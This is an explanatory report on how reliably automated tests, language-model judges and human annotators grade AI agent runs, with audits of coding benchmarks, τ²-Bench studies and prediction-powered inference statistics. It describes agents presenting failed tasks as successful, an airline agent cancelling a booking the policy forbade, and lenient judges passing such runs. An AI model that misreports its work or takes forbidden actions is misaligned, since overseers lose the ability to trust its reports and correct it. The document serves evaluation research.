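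This is roughly consistent with the 44% above, although it looks much milder, because the two percentages have different denominators. In Lù and colleagues' data, the experts passed roughly 260 of every 1,000 runs. The checks marked about 115 of those 260 as failures, which is 44%. They marked about 827 runs as failures in total, so the 115 mistakes are only 14% of the runs they failed. When most runs fail, a check can be right about nearly all the runs it fails and still miss a large share of the successes.

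Coding tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is an audit of 138 problems from the same benchmark that METR used. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The two main flaws were these:

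- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded particular details of implementation. For one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name crashes the tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description reports a single bug in a function for modular roots, but the tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

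The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

This finding complicates METR's study a little, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. When it checked this assumption on 27 problems, it found one for which maintainers would have merged a failing patch. But METR did not choose those problems at random, and with so few of them the true rate could be several times higher. In that case the 24-point gap would be somewhat too large, though maintainers still rejected many patches that had passed.

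Overly strict tests also give an advantage to models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered this parameter from the software's release notes, so passing a problem like this is better evidence of memory than of skill.

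### Why the same kind of check can be too strict or too lenient

A false pass is a result that an automatic check accepts but a careful person would reject, and a false fail is one that the check rejects but a careful person would accept. Loosening the check to accept more results can remove some false fails but can also add false passes. A single check can make many errors of both kinds, since it can require one specific function name and also miss a serious bug.

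OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch passes. Human reviewers named poor coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, about twice as often as OpenAI's automated reviewers did. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if the 30% estimate is right, the broken tasks they pass must make up at least roughly a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

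According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%. These numbers deserve less weight than the human reviews because a language model judged which patches were correct and Datacurve has an interest in the result.

A check is too lenient when the quality of the work depends on something the check does not measure. Readability is the usual example, but checks can also miss much more basic errors. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the official checks of several benchmarks, describes a biology task in which the agent has to list the genes whose activity differs between samples. The check only counts genes that belong on the list, so including wrong genes does not lower the score. In τ²-Bench, the successor to the airline benchmark,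 the audit found 24 tasks out of 146 in which an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, presumably because the right response is to leave the data unchanged.

A check is too strict when it accepts only the solution its author had in mind. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a case in which an agent added the right column to a spreadsheet, but in position D, while the test script checked only column C. Coding benchmarks have this problem because they reuse tests from pull requests. OpenAI points out that people write those tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible fix.

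Automatic checks rarely pass a failed run or fail a successful one when the task has only one acceptable result. In WorkArena's office tasks, the agent fills in forms and updates records, and the checks compare specific fields with specific values. These checks had a precision of 100% and a recall of 91.9% in Lù and colleagues' data, and Dong and colleagues found no errors among 24 fail verdicts on WorkArena. AssistantBench consists of open questions about the live web, and its check recognised only one of the eight runs that the experts considered successful. Both benchmarks use fixed programs as checks, so the difference must come mostly from how many acceptable results each task allows.

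Lu and colleagues try to make their tests accept more valid solutions without accepting more bad ones. A language model first adapts the tests to the names and wording in the agent's patch, and the adapted tests then run as usual. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author must also write a deliberately lazy solution that should fail and an unusual but valid one that should pass. This seems a sensible way to look for both false passes and false failures. It is less clear how well it works, because Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction compared with SWE-Bench Pro but describe it in one place as a reduction in false passes and in another as a reduction in both kinds of error.

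It is hard to say which error is more common overall, because researchers mostly find the kind they look for. METR reviewed mainly patches that had passed. Dong and colleagues looked only at fails, and OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model had not solved. *Agentic Reward Modeling* is a partial exception. It first checked every pass from the OSWorld scripts, found no mistakes, and then turned to the fails.

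Everyday practice has the same bias. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that its researchers found in their own checks while building a suite of programming tasks. Of these, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. A surprising failure gives developers a reason to investigate, but a pass rarely does, so many false passes may go unnoticed. The paper suggests inspecting the answer key first when several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the key, because the check may be too strict.

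### Model judges make the opposite mistakes, or used to

A model judge can recognise that a sentence naming Acadia National Park answers the question. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on the same web runs, and the most precise one, based on GPT-4o, had a recall of 83.1% but a precision of only 69.8%. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of runs a grader passes for each run the experts pass. This ratio is 1.19 for the judge and 0.67 for the rule-based checks, so the judge overstated the success rate by about a fifth and the checks understated it by a third.

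Many of the judge's false passes came from accepting the agent's claims. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

The judges were even worse at detecting side effects, which the rule-based checks did not cover. The GPT-4o judge flagged 91.7% of the runs in which the experts saw a risk of side effects, but it flagged about 12 times as many runs as the experts did, and only 7.7% of its warnings were correct. It was much better at detecting repetition, with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 96.9%, perhaps because a loop is visible in the list of actions.

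These judges are old, and newer ones tend to be stricter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing judge cut the share of failed runs it passed from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successful runs it failed from 24% to 44%. The paper's own judge, which looks for screenshots relevant to each criterion, passed only 1% of the failed runs in one dataset and 8% in another, but still failed nearly a third of the successful ones. Developers still need to measure both errors when they use a stronger model, because the assumption that model judges are always too generous would now often be wrong.

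### What people overlook

People also miss faults, especially in long runs. After reading the judge's reasoning, the annotators in the same study changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure because the judge had pointed out a fault they had missed. Some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, but a judge that cites a particular screenshot is easy to check, so many of these changes were probably real corrections.

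How much people notice also depends on what researchers show them. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their two model annotators identified 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other identified 6 instead of 10. Human annotators would presumably miss more without screenshots too.

Reading code is a poor substitute for running it. METR's maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic tests, because the code was in its historical state, so METR told them that the patches had already passed a set of tests. Their verdicts therefore show what review adds to testing, but not how well they would have judged the patches without test results. They also rejected 32% of the patches that had actually been merged, which shows how much the final decision depends on taste. They rated about 85% of those human-written patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable,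 so many of the rejections were over final details.

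## Do automatic tests, model judges and people reach the same verdict on the same run?

Studies that compare graders usually test one or two of them on a new set of runs, so differences between the studies' results may come from the runs as much as from the graders. Im avoided this problem by applying four automatic graders to the same 2,160 runs. Two people also labelled 120 of those runs. The graders often disagreed. The model judge, the kind of grader companies tend to rely on when they have no answer key, passed nearly every run.

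### The runs and the four graders

The runs come from τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark by Barres and colleagues. Its fictional airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools for reading this data and six for changing it. The fictional shop works much the same way. In many tasks, the customer wants something company policy forbids, and the agent should refuse.

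Im used all 50 airline tasks and 40 of the shop's tasks. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Each model attempted every task 12 times, sometimes with extra safeguards around it.

The four graders were these:

- The outcome check is the benchmark's own scoring. It compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- The model judge is GPT-4.1 mini. It reads the customer's situation, the messages and the tool calls, but has neither the answer key nor the policy. Im ran it twice on every run and counted a split verdict as a pass.
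- The judge with the policy is the same model with the same prompt, plus the full policy document.
- The simple rule, which Im calls the boundary evaluator, involves no language model. It compares whether the answer key contains any change to the data with whether the agent made one.

The rule has four possible results:

| | The agent changed data | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The key contains a change | Pass | Fail (missed action) |
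| The key contains no change | Fail (premature commitment) | Pass (correct refusal) |

The rule does not depend on what the agent changed. The airline agent that cancelled B-4471 instead of B-4417 would pass, because the task called for a change and the agent made one.

### A forbidden cancellation

In Im's main example run, a customer asks the airline to cancel a reservation more than 24 hours old and says the cancellation has already been approved. The policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. The agent never establishes that any of these conditions holds, so it should refuse. It calls `cancel_reservation` anyway, the tool cancels the booking without checking the policy, and the conversation ends politely.

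The outcome check fails this run because the reservation should still exist. The simple rule also fails it and labels it a premature commitment. The judge understandably passes it, since the customer asked for a cancellation, the agent made the call, and the tool reported success. If success means doing what the customer asked, the judge is right. Only the policy shows that the agent should have refused, but adding the policy to this judge's prompt barely helped.

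### A consistent judge that passes nearly everything

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of the runs, but it agreed with the outcome check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the outcome check failed (92.3%), and failed only 17 runs that the outcome check passed.

These counts imply that the judge passed 95.6% of all runs and the outcome check passed 53.4%. A program that passed every run would have agreed with the outcome check 53.4% of the time. The judge, which read the transcripts, agreed with it less than three percentage points more often, and Cohen's kappa between the two graders is about 0.07.

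When a judge passes nearly everything, its agreement with the outcome check depends mostly on how often the agent succeeds. This is presumably why agreement ranged from 48.8% for the smaller agent on the airline tasks to 68.3% for the larger agent on the shop tasks.

The 98.2% is also less impressive than it sounds, partly because the judge gives almost every run the same verdict. Two graders that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree on about 90% of them. The judge did better than that, so it is more consistent than chance alone would explain.

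*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 541,000 judgments by 21 models. For every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Judges that reliably repeated their verdicts often had a severe position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appeared.

### Which grader agrees with people?

Im used human labels to find out which grader was right. The sample of 120 runs covered different patterns of disagreement between the graders, so unusual patterns were overrepresented. Im corrected for this by weighting each run by how many of the 2,160 runs it represented. The table gives the weighted share of runs on which each grader matched the final human label. The last two columns give errors on the first question as shares of all runs. The bottom row shows a grader that always answers "yes".

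| Grader | Was the request handled correctly? | Was the policy respected? | Was it right to change the data or leave them alone? | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 0.818 | 0.653 | 0.758 | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Simple rule | 0.766 | 0.595 | 0.708 | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with the policy | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 0.584 | 0.672 | 0.575 | 39.9% | 1.8% |
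| Always "yes" | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.556 | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The outcome check scored 0.818 on the first question, which leaves little room for improvement, since the two annotators agreed on 84.2% of the runs before discussion. This comparison is rough because the annotators' figure is unweighted. The judge was barely better than always answering "yes". The simple rule came much closer to the outcome check, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant on any single question.

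The outcome check failed good runs somewhat more often than it passed bad ones. Errors in the answer key may be one reason. Princeton reports on its *Benchmark* page that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems. According to Princeton, some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark by Barres and colleagues, has since corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, but it is unclear how many errors remained in the version that Im used.

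The simulated customer can also cause a run to fail. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found that the customer had made a mistake in 47 of them, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible. The outcome check fails such a run regardless of who was at fault, whereas a person might excuse the agent.

### Nobody measured policy compliance well

On the second question, all four graders scored below 0.688, the score for answering "compliant" every time. This is unsurprising for the outcome check, because an agent that forgets to make a change the policy allows leaves the final database wrong but may have broken no rule. The judge passed so many runs that its score was bound to be close to 0.688, regardless of how well it applied the policy.

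The human labels are also least reliable here, since kappa was still only 0.306 after the annotators narrowed the question to whether the final state complied with the policy. Under that version, an agent could correct a misstep during the conversation and still count as compliant. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less affected when most answers are the same, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The two statistics therefore support different conclusions about whether narrowing the question helped.

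With labels this uncertain, a grader could apply the policy sensibly and still lose points. When Im used only the runs on which both annotators had independently agreed, the graders' ranking on this question changed. Im therefore declines to rank them on it, which seems right. Given this result, a verdict from any of the four shouldn't count as evidence that an agent follows the rules.

### What a stronger judge and the policy changed

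GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, and Im gave it only the first 600 characters of each tool result. Im also cut the middle out of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters, which affected 57 of the 120 labelled runs. When Im repeated the grading of all 120 with complete transcripts, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement with people changed by at most 0.02.

Im also tried two stronger models from OpenAI on the complete transcripts. In the table below, a forbidden write is a change the agent should not have made, and a fully correct run is one whose final human labels were "yes" on all three questions.

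| Grader | Agreement on whether the request was handled correctly | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.604 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 0.615 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 0.615 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0.580 | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0.766 | 0 | 2 |
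| Outcome check | 0.818 | 0 | 9 |

GPT-4.1 was no better than its smaller version. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, was clearly better when it did not have the policy. Its false passes and false fails each made up about 13% of runs, so its estimate of the overall success rate would have been nearly right, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes.

With the policy, Sol made no false passes, but it wrongly failed 40 of the 55 good runs, which is 42% of all runs. Its agreement with people fell to 0.580, about the same as always answering "yes". A company that puts avoiding harmful actions above almost everything else might accept this because the judge's passes were very reliable, but most companies would not want a grader that fails so many good runs.

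Im did not establish why the policy had this effect. The reason may be its many small procedural rules, such as that the agent may make only one tool call at a time, must not write to the customer in the same turn, and must not give subjective recommendations. A strict reader could find some violation in most conversations, whereas the annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state. Telling the judge which violations should fail a run might therefore help more than giving it the policy alone.

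### How much weight the study can bear

The figures on forbidden writes come from only 11 runs. If Sol passes six of them, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths. This range is too narrow if several runs came from the same task, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes when it repeats a task.

A bigger problem with the claim that the simple rule caught all 11 forbidden writes is that the rule could not have missed any. Im counted a run as a forbidden write if the annotators said the decision about the data was wrong and the agent made a change where the answer key contained none. The rule tests for exactly that second condition.

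A fairer test uses all 53 runs in which the annotators thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. The outcome check marked 40 of these runs as failures, Sol without the policy marked 34, the simple rule 24, and the default judge eight. In 25 of the 29 runs the rule missed, the task called for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Sol finds more of the bad decisions than the rule, but it also fails more good runs.

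Im designed the comparison and was one of its two annotators. Withholding the automatic verdicts reduces the risk of bias, but the annotators still had to make some judgement calls. While settling their disagreements, they decided that an agent must still carry out a request the customer has confirmed, even if the customer then ends the conversation. This decision affected seven runs. The simple rule fails any run in which an expected change did not happen, so the decision could account for up to seven of the 24 failures it caught.

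Im also repeated the analysis without the adjudicated labels. The rule's lead over the judge on the first question was 0.186, compared with 0.182 in the full sample, so the main result does not depend on how the annotators resolved their disagreements.

The 92.3% figure applies to a small model from April 2025 and doesn't describe model judges in general. Im paid $6.96 to run Sol on the 120 labelled runs, with and without the policy. At that rate, grading all 2,160 runs would have cost about $125 and been much more informative.

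The comparison between the rule and the judges is also somewhat unfair, because the rule uses part of the answer key. Im suggests that a company could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. That would work for questions about baggage allowances, which never require a change, but not for cancellations, where the right answer depends on when the customer booked, what ticket she holds and whether she has insurance. Somebody would first have to apply the policy to each cancellation request, which is the difficult part of the job.

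Still, such a crude rule does surprisingly well, and *SABER* (2025), an analysis of runs on the original τ-bench, suggests a reason. Each additional deviation in the number of data-changing calls reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on shop tasks. Some of this effect follows from the benchmark's definition of success, which depends largely on the final state of the data.

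### Confident closing messages

A second study suggests that the trouble extends beyond Im's small judge. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 runs from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard, by agents from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed the outcome check. Advani sorted the failures with a program that searches the agent's last message for phrases. It labels a run a false success, in which the agent presents a failed task as done, if it finds phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and an honest failure if it finds phrases such as "I cannot". A person checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5%.

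False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the benchmark's airline and shop tasks but only 3% in its telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can use tools to check whether the phone problem is fixed, which may make it harder for an agent to claim success too early. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks produced only 15 false successes.

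Advani then tested whether five model judges could distinguish false successes from real ones. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message omitted from the prompt.

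This complements Im's finding. A judge that is merely too lenient can still have a high AUROC if it is less confident about bad runs than about good ones. Advani's judges could hardly distinguish good runs from bad ones, so making the judges stricter would not have solved the problem.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose a little, from 0.576 with the full transcript to 0.632 when the prompt also included the task's specification and list of expected actions. Advani compares the 0.632 with the 0.640 above and concludes that the judges failed to use the added information. That comparison is misleading because the 0.640 came from a prompt without the agent's last message. But 0.632 is still a poor score for a judge given the correct actions.

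Advani's explanation is that judges mistake confident language for evidence. The most direct test rewrote only the last message of 50 honest failures, so that the agent claimed success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure. The wording clearly matters, but about three-quarters of the verdicts did not change, so it can't be the whole explanation.

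The label "false success" also covers two different situations. The agent may say that it issued a refund when it didn't, or, as in Im's example, it may truthfully say that it cancelled a booking when the policy forbade the cancellation. Advani's program checks the wording and the outcome verdict but not whether the claimed action took place. The judges were asked whether the agent completed "the user's task", and "yes" is a defensible answer in the second situation, so some of their apparent errors may come from the wording of the question.

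Advani's alternative to a judge is a small program that learns which words and pairs of words distinguish false successes from real ones. It scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. When the program selected a tenth of the runs for a person to review, its selection contained 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection, but half of the runs it selected were false alarms. Like Im's rule, the program had an advantage over the judges because it learned from runs that the outcome check had already graded. Advani also trained such programs on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, and vice versa. Each program's average score over the two directions was below 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the simplest version's score to 0.83.

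Model judges can do much better when asked a narrower question. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), the judge grades one specific criterion at a time. It receives the task, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, but not the trajectory. Experts labelled a sample without seeing the judge's grades, and among 84 criteria for one of the agents, the judge wrongly passed only one. However, the criteria partly serve as an answer key, and someone has to write roughly four for every task.

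## How can a small set of human labels correct a large set of automatic scores?

A lenient automatic judge is still useful if the evaluator knows how lenient it is. People label a few hundred runs that the judge has also graded, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's average error on those runs from its pass rate on thousands of others. Angelopoulos and colleagues published this method in *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), an equivalent method for scoring generated text dates from 2018, but it improved efficiency by only about 10% with the automatic scores of that time.

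The method removes the judge's bias if the items for human labelling are chosen at random and labelled correctly. However, it saves almost no human work for some of the judges in the previous section.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a company has 2,200 runs by one agent. It picks 200 at random for people to label, and a model judge grades all 2,200. For each run, let g be the judge's verdict and h the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

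corrected rate = (mean of g on the unlabelled runs) − (mean of g − h on the labelled runs)

The judge passes 80% of the 2,000 unlabelled runs. On the 200 labelled runs, it makes 34 false passes and 4 false fails, so its pass rate is too high by (34 − 4)/200, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 65%.

To see why this is unbiased, let p be the judge's long-run pass rate on runs of this kind and θ the rate at which people would pass them. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, the first term would average p and the second would average p − θ, so the difference would average θ. This holds however bad the judge is, but it requires p and θ to be the same for the labelled and unlabelled runs, so the company has to pick the labelled ones at random.

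The estimate also has a margin of error. On each labelled run, the judge's error g − h is +1 for a false pass, −1 for a false fail and 0 otherwise. If a is the share of false passes and b the share of false fails, the variance of that error is a + b − (a − b)². The labelled and unlabelled runs are separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + [a + b − (a − b)²]/n

where N is the number of unlabelled runs and n the number of labelled ones. In this case,

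variance = 0.80 × 0.20/2,000 + (0.19 − 0.15²)/200 ≈ 0.00092

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or about 3.0 percentage points. The 200 labels alone would have given a variance of 0.65 × 0.35/200 ≈ 0.00114 and a standard error of 3.4 points. To reach 3.0 points without the judge, people would have to label about 248 runs, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts replaced about 48 human labels.

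That gain is modest, but trusting the judge without correction is much worse. The uncorrected verdicts give a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 82%, which is narrow but far from 65%. The corrected interval runs from about 59% to 71%.

Having the judge grade more runs would barely help, because over 90% of the variance comes from the 200 labelled runs. Even with unlimited verdicts, the standard error would be 2.9 points. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar plateau when scoring product search results. Adding judge verdicts on 60,000 searches to 30 human-labelled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would give without the judge. Those verdicts cost $946, but verdicts on 3,000 searches gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47.

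A better judge helps far more. Suppose a second judge makes 6 false passes and 2 false fails on the same 200 runs, and passes 67% of the other 2,000. On average it overstates the pass rate by 2 points, so the corrected rate is again 65%. The standard error falls to about 1.8 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 740 labelled runs.

The second judge is less biased, but its main advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes. A judge that passes every run would overstate the agent's success rate by 35 points, and the correction would remove all of that bias. The remaining variance would be exactly that of the human labels, because the judge's error on each run is 1 − h. The 2,000 verdicts the company paid for would therefore add no information.

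### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have an older solution to the same problem, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which they use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It describes the judge by two rates. Sensitivity, s, is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity, c, is the share of bad runs that it fails. People passed 130 of the 200 labelled runs in the first case and failed 70, so

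s = 126/130 ≈ 0.969 and c = 36/70 ≈ 0.514

The judge's passes consist of good runs that it passed correctly and bad runs that it passed by mistake:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

With the numbers above, θ = (0.80 + 0.514 − 1)/(0.969 + 0.514 − 1) = 0.314/0.484 ≈ 0.65, the same answer as before.

The two methods agree exactly here because the judge happened to pass 80% of both the labelled and the unlabelled runs. If it had passed 82% of the unlabelled runs, PPI would have given 67% and this formula 69%. The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.48, and dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any chance error in the numerator. The resulting standard error is 5.1 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the 200 labels alone.

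The example reflects a general result. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, the sensitivity-and-specificity formula has a higher variance than basic PPI unless the judge is perfect. The formula is appealing because a company might hope to measure s and c once and reuse them for other agents, but this often fails, as described below.

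### Giving the judge the right weight

Basic PPI is also flawed, because it gives the judge's verdicts full weight. In the first case, people passed 126 of the 160 labelled runs that the judge passed (79%) and 4 of the 40 that it failed (10%). The human pass rate was therefore 69 percentage points higher for runs the judge passed than for runs it failed, but the basic formula treats this difference as 100 points.

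PPI++, a refinement by the inventors of PPI, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

corrected rate = (mean of h on the labelled runs) + λ × (mean of g on the unlabelled runs − mean of g on the labelled runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the human labels alone. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. Evaluators can therefore choose the value with the smallest variance, a step known as power tuning:

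λ* = Cov(g, h)/[(1 + n/N) × Var(g)]

For verdicts of 0 or 1, Cov(g, h)/Var(g) is the 69-point difference just described, so λ* = 0.69/1.1 ≈ 0.63. The corrected rate stays at 65%, but the standard error falls from 3.0 to 2.8 points. With enough labels to estimate λ well, the tuned method is at least as precise as using the labels alone, whereas basic PPI can be less precise.

The table compares the methods in both cases. All standard errors are in percentage points.

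| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| False passes and false fails in 200 runs | 34 and 4 | 6 and 2 |
| Corrected success rate | 65% | 65% |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard error, sensitivity and specificity | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Standard error, basic PPI | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Standard error, PPI++ | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Labels that basic PPI is worth | 248 | about 740 |
| Labels that PPI++ is worth | about 290 | about 820 |

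The gain from PPI++ depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

equivalent number of labels = n/[1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is worth about one and a half labels without the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the two thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6 and 0.43. The first judge has a ρ² of 0.33 and the second 0.83.

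Real graders of agents can do considerably worse. Im's error rates from the previous section imply that, with unlimited automatic verdicts, each human label combined with the default GPT-4.1 mini judge would be as informative as 1.01 human labels alone. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would raise that to about 1.3, the simple rule to 1.4 and the outcome check to 1.7. These figures are rough because they rest on 120 labelled runs, but they show that a crude program can be more useful for this purpose than an expensive language-model judge.

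### Why the savings are often less than half

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat optimally tuned PPI++ if it has only the same pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of labels, so we should not expect a better formula to make up for an inaccurate judge.

The second result is about agents that are better than their judges. If the judge agrees with people on at least half of the runs, but no more often than the agent succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Using the judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, no matter how many runs it grades.

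Suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 runs, and a judge catches all 20 failures but also marks 20 good runs as failures. The judge agrees with people 98% of the time, which equals the agent's success rate. Despite this high agreement, half of the judge's warnings are false. Its squared correlation with the human labels, ρ², is 0.49, so each human label is worth only 1.96 labels used without the judge.

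High agreement doesn't guarantee even a gain of that size. When nearly every run succeeds, a judge that passes nearly all of them at random can agree with people most of the time and have an average error of zero, although its verdicts give no information about which runs succeeded.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities helped a little, and in one case raised the gain to slightly above a factor of two.

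The theorem's limit of two depends on how the judge's accuracy at judging compares with the agent's success rate at the task, and judging may be much easier. Checking that booking B-4417 is gone takes one database query, while cancelling it correctly takes a conversation and a reading of the policy. A judge with access to the answer key can therefore be far more accurate than the agent. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general version. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit is a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit is twenty. Actual gains can be far lower than these limits. In the first case above, the judge was right on 81% of runs and the agent succeeded on 65%, so the limit of two did not apply, but the automatic scores could still have multiplied the value of each human label by at most about 1.5.

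The condition is more likely to apply as agents improve. A judge that is right on 90% of runs is more accurate than an agent that succeeds on 65%, but less accurate than one that succeeds on 95%. If a company upgrades its agent and keeps the same judge, the judge may save much less work than it used to.

### Comparing the methods when labels are few

The formulas above assume samples large enough for the usual approximations to work. Researchers check whether they do by measuring coverage, the share of repeated samples whose confidence interval contains the true value. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage.

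Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items with judges that were 60% to 80% accurate and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels. Intervals from the raw judge verdicts mostly missed the true value. Intervals from the corrected methods contained it close to 90% of the time even with 20 labels, though the sensitivity-and-specificity intervals tended to be too wide. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than basic PPI intervals. When the judge was only 60% accurate, the sensitivity-and-specificity intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

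Chen and colleagues then turned to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The data had 414 to 494 votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals. The researchers kept a random tenth of the human votes as labels, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, in percentage points |
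|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | n/a |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Basic PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27 to 30 |

PPI++ clearly does best in this comparison, but the table lacks a row for the human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing. This is not surprising, since their Youden's J was between 0.14 and 0.46 in the sample where Chen and colleagues report it.

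*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a further reason to avoid basic PPI. On two benchmarks of model answers, estimates from 100 human labels alone had only about a third of basic PPI's mean squared error. Anyone who uses PPI should include the tuning step and also report the estimate from the human labels alone.

The test closest to agent evaluation is in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026). It used 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had already labelled as safe or risky. The experts found a risk in about 52.5% of them and the model judge in 65.5%. Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels. The corrected intervals covered the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals from the judge alone nearly always missed it. The judge's correlation with the experts was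 0.59, so 100 labels were worth about 140 by the formula above.

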